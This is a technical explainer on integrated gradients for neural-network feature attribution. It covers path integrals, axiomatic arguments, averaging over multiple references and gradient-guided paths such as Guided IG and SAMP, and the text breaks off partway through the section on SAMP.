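# Integrated gradients with several references and curved paths: how they work, what sampling costs and whether the gains hold

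## Integrated gradients, references and paths

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining why a neural network produced its output for a particular input. It gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number called an attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to the output. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method. IG is one of the path attribution methods, which add up the model's gradients along a path through the space of possible inputs. The path starts at a reference, an input that stands for the absence of features (such as an all-black image), and ends at the input being explained. Many papers call the reference a "baseline".

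The original method uses one reference and a straight path. Researchers have since tried averaging over many references or using curved paths. To judge whether either change improves the explanations, readers need to know what the integral computes and how much it leaves for the user to choose.

### Why the gradient at the input misleads

The model is a function $F$ that takes features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as an image classifier's score for "dog". The gradient of $F$ consists of the partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone changes slightly. Computing all of them takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. In a linear model, the derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners routinely treat coefficient times feature value as a feature's contribution. Multiplying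 gradient by input applies the same practice to networks.

A score based on the gradient fails once the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score gives $x$ no credit, although only $x$ could have raised the output. Saturation is very common in image classifiers, because a class output near its maximum hardly responds to any single pixel.

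Even without saturation, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital in the second investment. But with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second for only \$10,000, which reverses the gradient's ranking. Ancona and colleagues call methods that measure sensitivity *local attribution methods* and methods that measure contribution relative to a reference *global attribution methods*.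 IG is global in this sense.

"Local" and "global" mean something else when applied to metrics. A local metric perturbs single inputs and measures how the already trained model responds, while a global metric removes the attributed features across a whole dataset and retrains the model. A global attribution method can do well or badly on either kind of metric. In a third usage, "local" covers any method that explains one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use it this way in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which makes IG local. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects plain gradients as unsuitable "local attribution methods", the same label Ancona and colleagues gave them.

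### The path integral

The remedy for saturation is to collect gradients all the way from the reference to the input. Let $x'$ be the reference and $\gamma(t)$ a path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of feature $i$ along this path is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

At each moment the feature earns the output's sensitivity to it, multiplied by the speed at which the feature itself is moving. A feature that stands still earns nothing, however steep the gradient. On the straight-line path, $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$, each feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out of the integral and leaves the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues:

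$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

A feature's credit is its change from the reference to the input times the average gradient along the line. For the saturated example with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the change is 2, so $x$ receives the full credit of 1.

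In practice a sum over $m$ equally spaced steps replaces the integral,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big),$$

at a cost of one gradient evaluation (a forward and a backward pass) per step; Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough for most of their models.

The property that gives the method much of its appeal is completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference. The proof takes the chain rule and one integration:

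$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t),$$

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = \sum_i A_i .$$

The path doesn't have to be straight, but the method needs derivatives along it, and networks with ReLU or max-pooling units have kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that the original paper's condition, differentiability almost everywhere, is too weak because a path can run along a kink for its whole length, as the line from (0,0) to (1,1) does for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. They proved completeness for Lipschitz continuous functions (those whose steepness has a fixed upper bound) on smooth paths along which the function is differentiable at almost every point.

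### One function, several complete answers

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the output rises from 0 at the reference (0,0) to 1 at the input (1,1). Since $\partial f/\partial x_1 = x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = x_1$, the attributions are $A_1 = \int x_2\,dx_1$ and $A_2 = \int x_1\,dx_2$.

| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $x_1 = x_2 = t$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ |
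| Curve, $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = t^2$ | $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$ | $\int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$ |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0, because $x_2 = 0$ while $x_1$ moves | 1, because $x_1 = 1$ while $x_2$ moves |

Lerma and Lucas interpret $A_1$ as the area under the path in the unit square and $A_2$ as the area above it. The two areas always add up to the whole square, so every row satisfies completeness, and completeness can't be used to choose between the paths. For this function, the feature that changes later gets more attribution because the other feature is already near its final value.

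The reference matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey keep the same function and input but move the reference to (1,0). The straight line then gives attributions of (0, 1), because only $x_2$ changes along it.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a given path, the integral is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, under a technical condition on how rich the class of models is. They call completeness "necessary but not sufficient" and conclude that the open question is which path to use.

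### What the axioms settle

Besides completeness, path methods share three properties, provided that the path depends only on the reference and the input and never on the model:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: a weighted sum of two models gets the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.

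In a 2004 paper on how participants should split the cost of a joint project, Eric Friedman proved the converse, that every method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property is a path method or a weighted average of path methods, along monotone paths (paths on which no feature doubles back). He assumed that costs never fall as demand rises and that shares are never negative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks, where the output can fall as a feature increases and attributions can be negative.

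Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the transferred claim is false. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and paths that double back then satisfy the axioms too. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, a path could go once around the edge of the unit square ($x_1$ up, $x_2$ up, $x_1$ down, $x_2$ down) before moving $x_1$ and then $x_2$ up again. The resulting attributions, (−1, 2), satisfy completeness but give $x_1$ a negative attribution, even though the function never falls in that square when $x_1$ rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may receive a negative attribution if the output never falls along any monotone path from reference to input. With this axiom, Friedman's characterization holds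 for continuously differentiable models and, under some conditions on the paths, for networks with ReLU and max units.

These axioms may be of little use to a user. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method, including IG, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, such as whether it relies on a spurious feature. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does mean that axioms alone can't show how good a path or a reference is.

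### The case for the straight line

The best-known argument for the straight line within the family is symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the reference and equal values at the input, they should get equal attributions. In the table above, only the straight line meets this requirement.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that always satisfies the symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that the axiom applies only when the two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, so a path can curve in all other cases without violating it. They constructed such a path by adding to the straight line a curved term that is zero when the features match. They called this counterexample artificial and saw no reason to prefer it.

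Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, added a second requirement that, together with symmetry, leaves only the straight line. This requirement, affine scale invariance, means that attributions should not change when someone converts a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Suppose we rescale every feature that changes so that it is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. Because these features now start at the same value and end at the same value, symmetry forces them to move in step, and the path is the diagonal of a cube. Undoing the rescaling turns this diagonal into the straight line between the original reference and input.

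The straight line also stays straight under any linear change of coordinates, including those that mix features. If we rotate the axes so that one points from the reference to the input, only that coordinate changes along the line, and it gets all the credit. A curved path also moves in directions in which the input and the reference do not differ, and can credit those as well. This argument for the straight line is weaker for pixels or table columns, whose axes have a meaning, than for a network's internal activations, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary.

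IG with a zero reference is the Aumann–Shapley rule, a 1974 method from economics for sharing costs. The rule raises all participants' demands in proportion from zero to their full size and charges each participant for the marginal cost as it accrues. It splits credit in ways that often look fair. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, attributions from a zero reference are proportional to the feature values. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2,2) with reference (0,0), the rule gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. The Shapley value from game theory, which switches features from reference to input one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each feature half.

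The Shapley value also preserves symmetry, but it is an average over paths, so the uniqueness result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, which covers only single monotone paths, does not apply to it. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1,3) and a zero reference, IG gives all the attribution to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two seems "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer further sets of axioms that single out IG even among methods that average over paths, but they still think it unlikely that one attribution method is best everywhere, which seems right. The straight line is the natural default for someone who wants one fixed path and knows nothing about the data.

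### Two complaints about the original recipe

Usually one does know something about the data, and none of the arguments above takes it into account.

Because IG multiplies by the factor $x_i - x_i'$, any pixel that matches the reference gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. With a black reference, this affects every black pixel, which is a problem for a model that identifies a blackbird, as Lundstrom and colleagues mention. A white reference causes the same problem for white pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because the score there is close to zero and the image carries no signal. They also warned that a near-zero score is not enough by itself, because an adversarially altered photograph can score zero too, and using it as the reference would leave traces of the alteration in the attributions. Curving the path does not help as long as it stays monotone,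 because a feature that starts and ends at the same value is constant along the path and still gets zero attribution. The direct solution is to change the reference or use several.

The other complaint is about the images along the line, which are dimmed copies of the input photograph when the reference is a black image and double exposures when it is another photograph. Sarpong and Commey note that the early part of a line from a zero reference can lie outside the region the data occupy, where training has not constrained the gradients. IG gives those gradients the same weight as any others. Gradients of deep networks also fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, and Lundstrom and colleagues report that researchers generally blame this for the speckled look of IG's attribution maps.

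Saturation is still a problem here. Where the output is flat along the path, the contributions of all features must sum to zero, but individual pixels can still accumulate positive and negative amounts unrelated to the rise in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the Shapley value because it evaluates the network on mixtures of reference and input unlike anything in training, and the same objection applies to their own straight path. A curved path can avoid such regions, but it may lose symmetry, and if the model's gradients determine the path, linearity is no longer guaranteed either.

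## Averaging over several references

A pixel that happens to match one reference rarely matches a hundred different ones. Computing IG from each of many references and averaging the results therefore removes the blind spot that a single black or white image creates. The references usually come from a probability distribution $D$, and the attribution becomes an expectation:

$$\bar{A}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

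In the second form the position $\alpha$ on the line is random too, uniform between 0 and 1. A program can draw a reference, compute the gradient at one random step on its path, and average many such draws. Completeness holds for each reference separately, so it carries over to the average:

$$\sum_i \bar{A}_i = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The attributions now explain the gap between the output at the input and the average output over the references.

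In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at (1,1), the straight line from (0,0) gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2). From (0,1), only $x_1$ changes, so it receives the whole increase and the attributions are (1, 0). The average is (3/4, 1/4), which sums to 1 because the output is 0 at both references and 1 at the input. The function and the input are symmetric in the two features, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the references. Averaging preserves symmetry only if $D$ is also symmetric in the features. It preserves implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy property whenever $D$ does not depend on the model.

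Averaging the attributions can give a different result from averaging the references first. The references (0,1) and (1,0) give attributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (1/2, 1/2). The midpoint of the two references, (1/2, 1/2), has an output of 1/4, and using it as a single reference gives attributions of (3/8, 3/8).

### What counts as absent

Most networks need a value for every feature, so a user has to choose values to represent missing ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from health records. A blood sugar level of zero is fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent an unknown level.

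They compared the usual black image with several alternatives on Inception V4, an image classifier. Two of these are single images computed from the input. A blurred copy removes detail in an intuitive way, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. The valid image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, so no pixel is automatically ignored, but it carries a lot of information about the input and so represents missing information poorly.

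Using a distribution $D$ instead of a single reference value treats an absent feature's value as unknown, and $D$ describes what it might have been. The table lists the main choices of $D$. The names beginning with IG are those used in *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023).

| Method | References | An absent feature ... |
|---|---|---|
| IG-Uniform | Images of uniform random noise | could have any valid value |
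| IG-SG | The input plus Gaussian noise | has roughly its present value |
| IG-SQ | As IG-SG, but with squared gradients | has roughly its present value |
| Expected Gradients | Training examples | has the value it has in some other example |
| Local Path Integration | Training examples with similar model outputs | has the value it has in some similar example |

Adversarial references, which come from pushing the input along the model's gradients until the prediction changes, are closer in spirit to curved paths.

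A single image of uniform noise matches the input at a few pixels by chance, which leaves specks in the map. Averaging over several noise images removes them. But every path still starts from an image that looks like television static, because uniform noise draws each pixel independently. This is a crude assumption, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

**Gaussian noise.** With a reference $x' = x + \varepsilon$, the quantity to average becomes

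$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big).$$

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that IG-SG closely resembles SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages attribution maps over noisy copies of the input. One version of SmoothGrad multiplies gradients by the whole noisy image, while IG-SG multiplies them by only the noise. That version also takes gradients only at the noisy image, while IG-SG takes them along the line between the noisy image and the input. They suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer use one pixel to represent its whole group.

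When the references are made by adding symmetric noise $\varepsilon$ to the input, every feature in a linear model gets an expected attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it. This is because the gradient is a constant $w_i$ and $-w_i\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero. Completeness also requires the expected attributions to sum to zero, since the model's average output over the references equals its output at the input. In a deep network, nonzero attributions come from the curvature of the output near the input, from clipping the noise to valid pixel values, and from sampling error. IG-SQ squares the gradients, which discards their signs, so the attributions no longer sum to an output difference and the method no longer satisfies linearity.

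*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which draws its references at random from the training set. Its purpose was to penalise a network during training for undesirable attributions, such as ones that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Running full IG at every training step was too slow for this. One random reference and one random point on the path per example were enough, because the errors average out over many training steps and the whole training set eventually serves as the reference. The same method can explain a finished model, with more draws per input.

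For a linear model, Expected Gradients gives $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the training data. In the health example, the attributions would explain why this patient's predicted risk differs from the average patient's. That comparison is sensible, and the reference values come from real patients. With images, however, a random training photograph differs from the input in the background as much as in the object. This may be why the method often assigns too much importance to the background, as Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) found in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*.

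Choosing among these families by looking at the maps is risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after altering a patch in the top left corner of each image so that its brightness encoded the correct digit. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which used no information about the network, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation. Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which reference is best, and asked whether using a distribution of references simply postpones the problem.

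### Shapley values with random references

The Shapley value needs a reference too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with one reference Baseline Shapley and the version that averages over references drawn from $D$ Random Baseline Shapley. Expected Gradients also averages over references, but it follows a straight line from each one, whereas Random Baseline Shapley averages over all the orders in which the features can be changed. Both methods distribute the same total, $F(x)$ minus the average output over the references. For $x_1 x_2$ with references (0,0) and (0,1), both give (3/4, 1/4). They differ for functions such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, even with a single reference.

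Another version of the Shapley value handles missing features by conditioning. It fixes the known features at their input values and averages the model's output over the data examples that share those values. This avoids unrealistic combinations of features, but the attributions then reflect patterns in the data as well as what the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all the data are split equally between the points $(x, y) = (1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the point to explain is a rare one at $(5,5)$. The average output is 2.5 and the output at $(5,5)$ is 25, which leaves 22.5 to distribute. Knowing that either feature equals 5 is enough to identify the rare point, so conditioning gives each feature 11.25, even though the model ignores $x$.

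References drawn at random from the same data give $y$ the full 22.5 and $x$ nothing, whether the attributions are calculated along a straight line or with the Shapley value. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the conditional version also gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features. This is a serious defect for anyone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature. Random references avoid it, but they require evaluating the model on combinations such as $x = 5$, $y = 1$, which the data do not contain.

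### References from the input's neighbourhood

Local Path Integration uses training examples as references, choosing those for which the model's outputs are similar to its outputs for the input. The method is motivated by weak dependence, a property that Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proposed in 2019. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ within each. An attribution method has weak dependence if the input affects its result only through the $w$ and $b$ of the region containing that input. Two inputs in the same region should then get the same attributions.

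IG violates this. Yang and colleagues use the function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1,\\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a zero reference. The line to (1.5, 1.5) spends its first stretch, from (0,0) to (1,1), where the gradient is (1, 3), and earns (1, 3) there. The remaining half unit has gradient (3, 1) and adds (1.5, 0.5), for a total of (2.5, 3.5). The line to (4,4) has the same first stretch followed by three units of the second gradient, which gives (1, 3) + (9, 3) = (10, 6). The same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies at both inputs, yet $x_2$ comes out ahead at one and $x_1$ at the other.

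Whether this is a fault depends on what the attributions are meant to measure. IG measures how much each input contributed to the output's rise from 0 to 6 or to 16, and $x_2$ did contribute more of the first 6. Weak dependence requires something closer to the local slope. With a fixed reference, a method can't satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, because weak dependence requires identical attributions at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), while completeness requires them to sum to 6 at the first point and 16 at the second.

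Yang and colleagues propose placing the reference in the same linear region as the input, so that the path stays within that region. By their calculation, both inputs then get $\epsilon(3, 1)$, where $\epsilon$ is a scaling factor. In this example, a reference at $x - \delta(1,1)$ gives attributions of $\delta(3, 1)$, which sum to $4\delta$. As the reference approaches the input, the ratio stays at 3 to 1, but the output difference being explained shrinks to zero. At (1.5, 1.5), $\delta$ must be below 0.5 to keep the reference in the region, so the attributions account for less than 2 of the 6 units of output.

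Even the ratio of the attributions depends on where the reference lies, because each attribution still contains the factor $x_i - x_i'$. A reference at $x - (0.1, 0.3)$, in the same region, gives (0.3, 0.3), so the features look equally important. If many references share the input's region, the average attribution is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is now the mean of those references, and an input at that mean gets zero for every feature. Saturation also returns. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, any reference above 1 is on the same flat piece, so $x$ gets zero attribution.

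The method that Yang and colleagues built is looser than this argument, and probably better for it. It has an offline part, which runs once per model:

1. Run the network on all the training images and store the logits, the class scores before they become probabilities.
2. Group the images into neighbourhoods by applying k-means clustering to the logits.
3. Divide each neighbourhood into smaller clusters, keep the image closest to each cluster's centre, and record what share of the neighbourhood's images the cluster contains.

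To explain an input, the method computes its logits and finds the neighbourhood they belong to. It then draws references from the stored images in proportion to the recorded shares, and evaluates the gradient at one random point on the line from each reference to the input.

In the experiments, ImageNet's thousand classes fell into only nine neighbourhoods for one network and seven for another. Images within such a neighbourhood still differ greatly, and the lines between them must cross many linear regions. The references are therefore far enough from the input to leave an output difference worth explaining, but weak dependence does not hold in any strict sense. Yang and colleagues call for reference pixels that differ considerably from the input's, because a path has to cover some distance to get past saturation. That requirement conflicts with staying in one linear region. Smaller neighbourhoods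 would fit the theory better but leave less of an output difference to explain, particularly since the clustering already selects references whose outputs are similar to the input's.

The neighbourhoods come from the model's own logits, so $D$ depends on the model and linearity is no longer guaranteed. In return, the method explains why this image scores higher for "dog" than other images the network treats similarly, which is a more specific comparison than one with an arbitrary photograph.

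### References on the line itself

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, take their references from the straight line between an initial reference $x'$ and the input. Each one is a partly faded-in version of the input, $b_s = x' + s(x - x')$, with $s$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The path from $b_s$ to $x$ is then simply the last part of the original line:

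$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; b_s) = (x_i - x_i')\int_s^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ counts for every reference that starts before it. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that $s$ is at most $\alpha$, averaging over the references gives

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

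Averaging over references on the line is thus the same as computing IG once with unequal weights on the gradients. With uniform sampling, the weight is $\alpha$, so gradients near the initial reference count for little and gradients near the input count almost fully. This requires no random sampling and takes no more computation than ordinary IG. The attributions sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the line, as the general rule requires.

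This equivalence is useful mainly because it shows how little such averaging adds. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ remains, so a black pixel still gets zero attribution if the initial reference is black. Kamalov and colleagues instead emphasise that averaging makes attributions more stable. If the gradient along the line is a smooth signal plus independent noise, uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to one third, since $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. They confirmed this figure on three functions of three variables with artificial noise, but did not test a neural network.

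The weights also shrink the signal. For a linear model, whose gradient is constant, the attributions fall to one half, because $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions. The method can reduce relative noise only where the useful gradients lie towards the input's end of the line. In image classifiers they tend to lie towards the reference's end. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4 along the line from a black image and found that it rose early and then flattened. In the saturated example with reference 0 and input 2, the uniform weights reduce the credit for $x$ from 1 to 1/4, because the output stops rising halfway along the line.

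### How much still depends on the reference

Recent measurements suggest that the choice of reference can drastically change an attribution map. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) introduces an attribution method for VMamba, an image network that scans a picture as a sequence and carries information forward in a recurrent memory. The method passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer instead of integrating gradients, but it still satisfies completeness. Kakati and Puhan compared eight choices of reference on 1,000 ImageNet images, measuring how well each map's pixel ranking agreed with the ranking from a reference of uniform mean colour.

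| Reference | Output difference explained | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Light blur | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Medium blur | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Strong blur | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One uniform-noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

Black, white and mean-colour references give nearly identical output differences, but the method distributes them over the pixels in nearly unrelated ways. Averaging four noise images raised the agreement from 0.26 to 0.39, which is still low. The choice of reference also affected conclusions about the network's inner workings. On the first 250 images, the method assigned 30% of the output difference to the recurrent memory with noise references, 10% with mean colour and 56% with a strong blur. These figures are for one method and one architecture,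 and low agreement doesn't show which map is better, but the results depend too much on the reference to treat it as a technical detail.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, list earlier studies that found the same sensitivity in brain imaging, geoscience and credit-card data. Unlike the advocates of averaging, they respond by recommending one carefully chosen reference for each input. It should lie on the model's decision boundary, where two classes are equally probable, resemble the data, and be the closest such point to the input. Their search algorithm moves a starting point back and forth towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, in ever smaller steps, until the model's probability reaches 0.5.

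Morasso and colleagues are concerned with the sign of the attributions. In medicine it matters whether a larger hippocampus pushes the prediction towards "healthy" or towards "Alzheimer's", and taking absolute values, as many users do, discards that information. On synthetic data with two features, a reference among the data gave only positive attributions, while one outside the data gave both positive and negative ones. They say this happens because some paths cross the decision boundary more than once, so gradients from unrelated crossings are added together.

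All-positive attributions are not evidence of a better explanation, though. The shortest line from a smooth boundary to the input runs parallel to the gradient at the boundary, so each feature's displacement and gradient have the same sign there and their product is positive by construction. Morasso and colleagues therefore advise users to read the displacement and the accumulated gradient separately. They tested the approach only on synthetic two-class problems, the largest of which was a set of simulated brain images. With a thousand classes, it is not obvious which boundary point would be neutral.

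Their case for a single reference does point to a real drawback of averaging, which is that it merges the results of different comparisons. For $x_1 x_2$, the references (0,1) and (1,0) give all the credit to $x_1$ and to $x_2$ respectively. Their average, (1/2, 1/2), is also the result from (0,0) alone, so it doesn't show that the two comparisons disagreed completely. In a linear medical model, if a patient's hippocampus is larger than in one reference and smaller by the same amount than in another, averaging the two gives it zero attribution, although the model may depend on it strongly.

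That zero is still the correct answer to the question of what sets this patient apart from the group. Averaging is harmful when the references are combined without a question in mind, but much less so when $D$ matches the comparison the user wants. Someone asking why a patient's predicted risk is above average should draw references from all patients, and someone asking why the model did not classify the patient as healthy should draw them from healthy people. Some recent methods instead weight or select references by how well the resulting maps score on a test, so the test determines the comparison. Comparing the maps from individual references would show whether an average hides a disagreement, but this requires a full integral for each reference. Expected Gradients saves compute by taking a single random step per reference, which is far too noisy for comparing individual maps.

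## Paths that follow the model's gradients

Even with a better reference, the straight line from reference to input can cross regions where the gradients have little relation to the rise in the output. Several methods therefore use the model's gradients to choose the path. Guided IG, SAMP and Geodesic IG keep both endpoints and change the route between them. Adversarial Gradient Integration, IG² and FRInGe build a path outward from the input and use the point where it ends as the reference.

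### Guided IG

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the speckle in IG's maps to parts of the straight line where the gradients are large but the output barely changes. For one example image, this was the last 70% of the line from a black reference. Individual pixels accumulate credit there that does not average out, because the gradients at different points on the line are similar.

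The ideal path, in their view, minimises the total credit handed out regardless of sign:

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt .$$

Finding it would require knowing the gradients everywhere, so Guided IG approximates it with a greedy rule. Given an input and a reference, it starts at the reference and repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
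2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move these features towards their input values until the summed distance still to cover has shrunk by a fixed amount. If they all arrive early, pick the next 10%.
4. Credit each feature with its displacement times its partial derivative.

The path ends when every feature has its input value.

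For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$, the partial derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_2 + 0.1$ and $x_1$. A path that goes from the reference (0,0) to the input (1,1) in four equal steps, changing one feature at a time, moves half a unit per step.

| Step | Point | Gradient | Move | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | $x_2$ to 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0) | $x_2$ to 1 | 0 |
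| 3 | (0, 1) | (1.1, 0) | $x_1$ to 0.5, since $x_2$ has arrived | 0.55 to $x_1$ |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (1.1, 0.5) | $x_1$ to 1 | 0.55 to $x_1$ |

Guided IG gives (1.1, 0), while the straight line gives (0.6, 0.5). This example has no noise to avoid. Neither partial derivative is negative anywhere in the unit square, so every monotone path gives attributions that total exactly 1.1 and minimises the integral above. The greedy rule still picks an extreme path. Changing the small extra term from $0.1x_1$ to $0.1x_2$ flips the attributions to (0, 1.1), and the same flip happens however small the term is.

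Kapishnikov and colleagues limit how far the path can stray from the straight line by forcing it through evenly spaced points on that line, called anchors, and applying the rule separately to each segment. One anchor at (0.5, 0.5) changes the result to (0.85, 0.25). More anchors bring the result closer to that of IG, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a default.

Guided IG's path is monotone, so a pixel that matches the reference still gets zero attribution. Each point depends on the previous one, so the steps for one input can't be computed in parallel. The maps can also be unstable. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) got starkly different Guided IG maps on a GPU and a CPU. The two processors round numbers slightly differently, and in the example above a tiny difference is enough to change which feature moves first. Singhi and Kumari also compared maps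 before and after JPEG compression of the image. Guided IG got 0.85 on their stability score and IG got 2.62, where higher is better. This is weaker evidence of instability, because compression alters the image and some change in the map may be justified.

### SAMP

SAMP (Salient Manipulation Path) first moves the features with the largest expected gain, whereas Guided IG leaves the steepest features until last. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) base SAMP on what they call the Concentration Principle. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, and the best path is the one whose attributions have the largest variance. With three features, for example, attributions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) rank above (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

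The candidates are paths that switch a fixed number of features at a time from their starting values to their final ones. There are far too many to compare, so SAMP also searches greedily. At each step it computes the expected gain from moving each remaining feature all the way,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\big(x_j^{\text{end}} - x_j\big),$$

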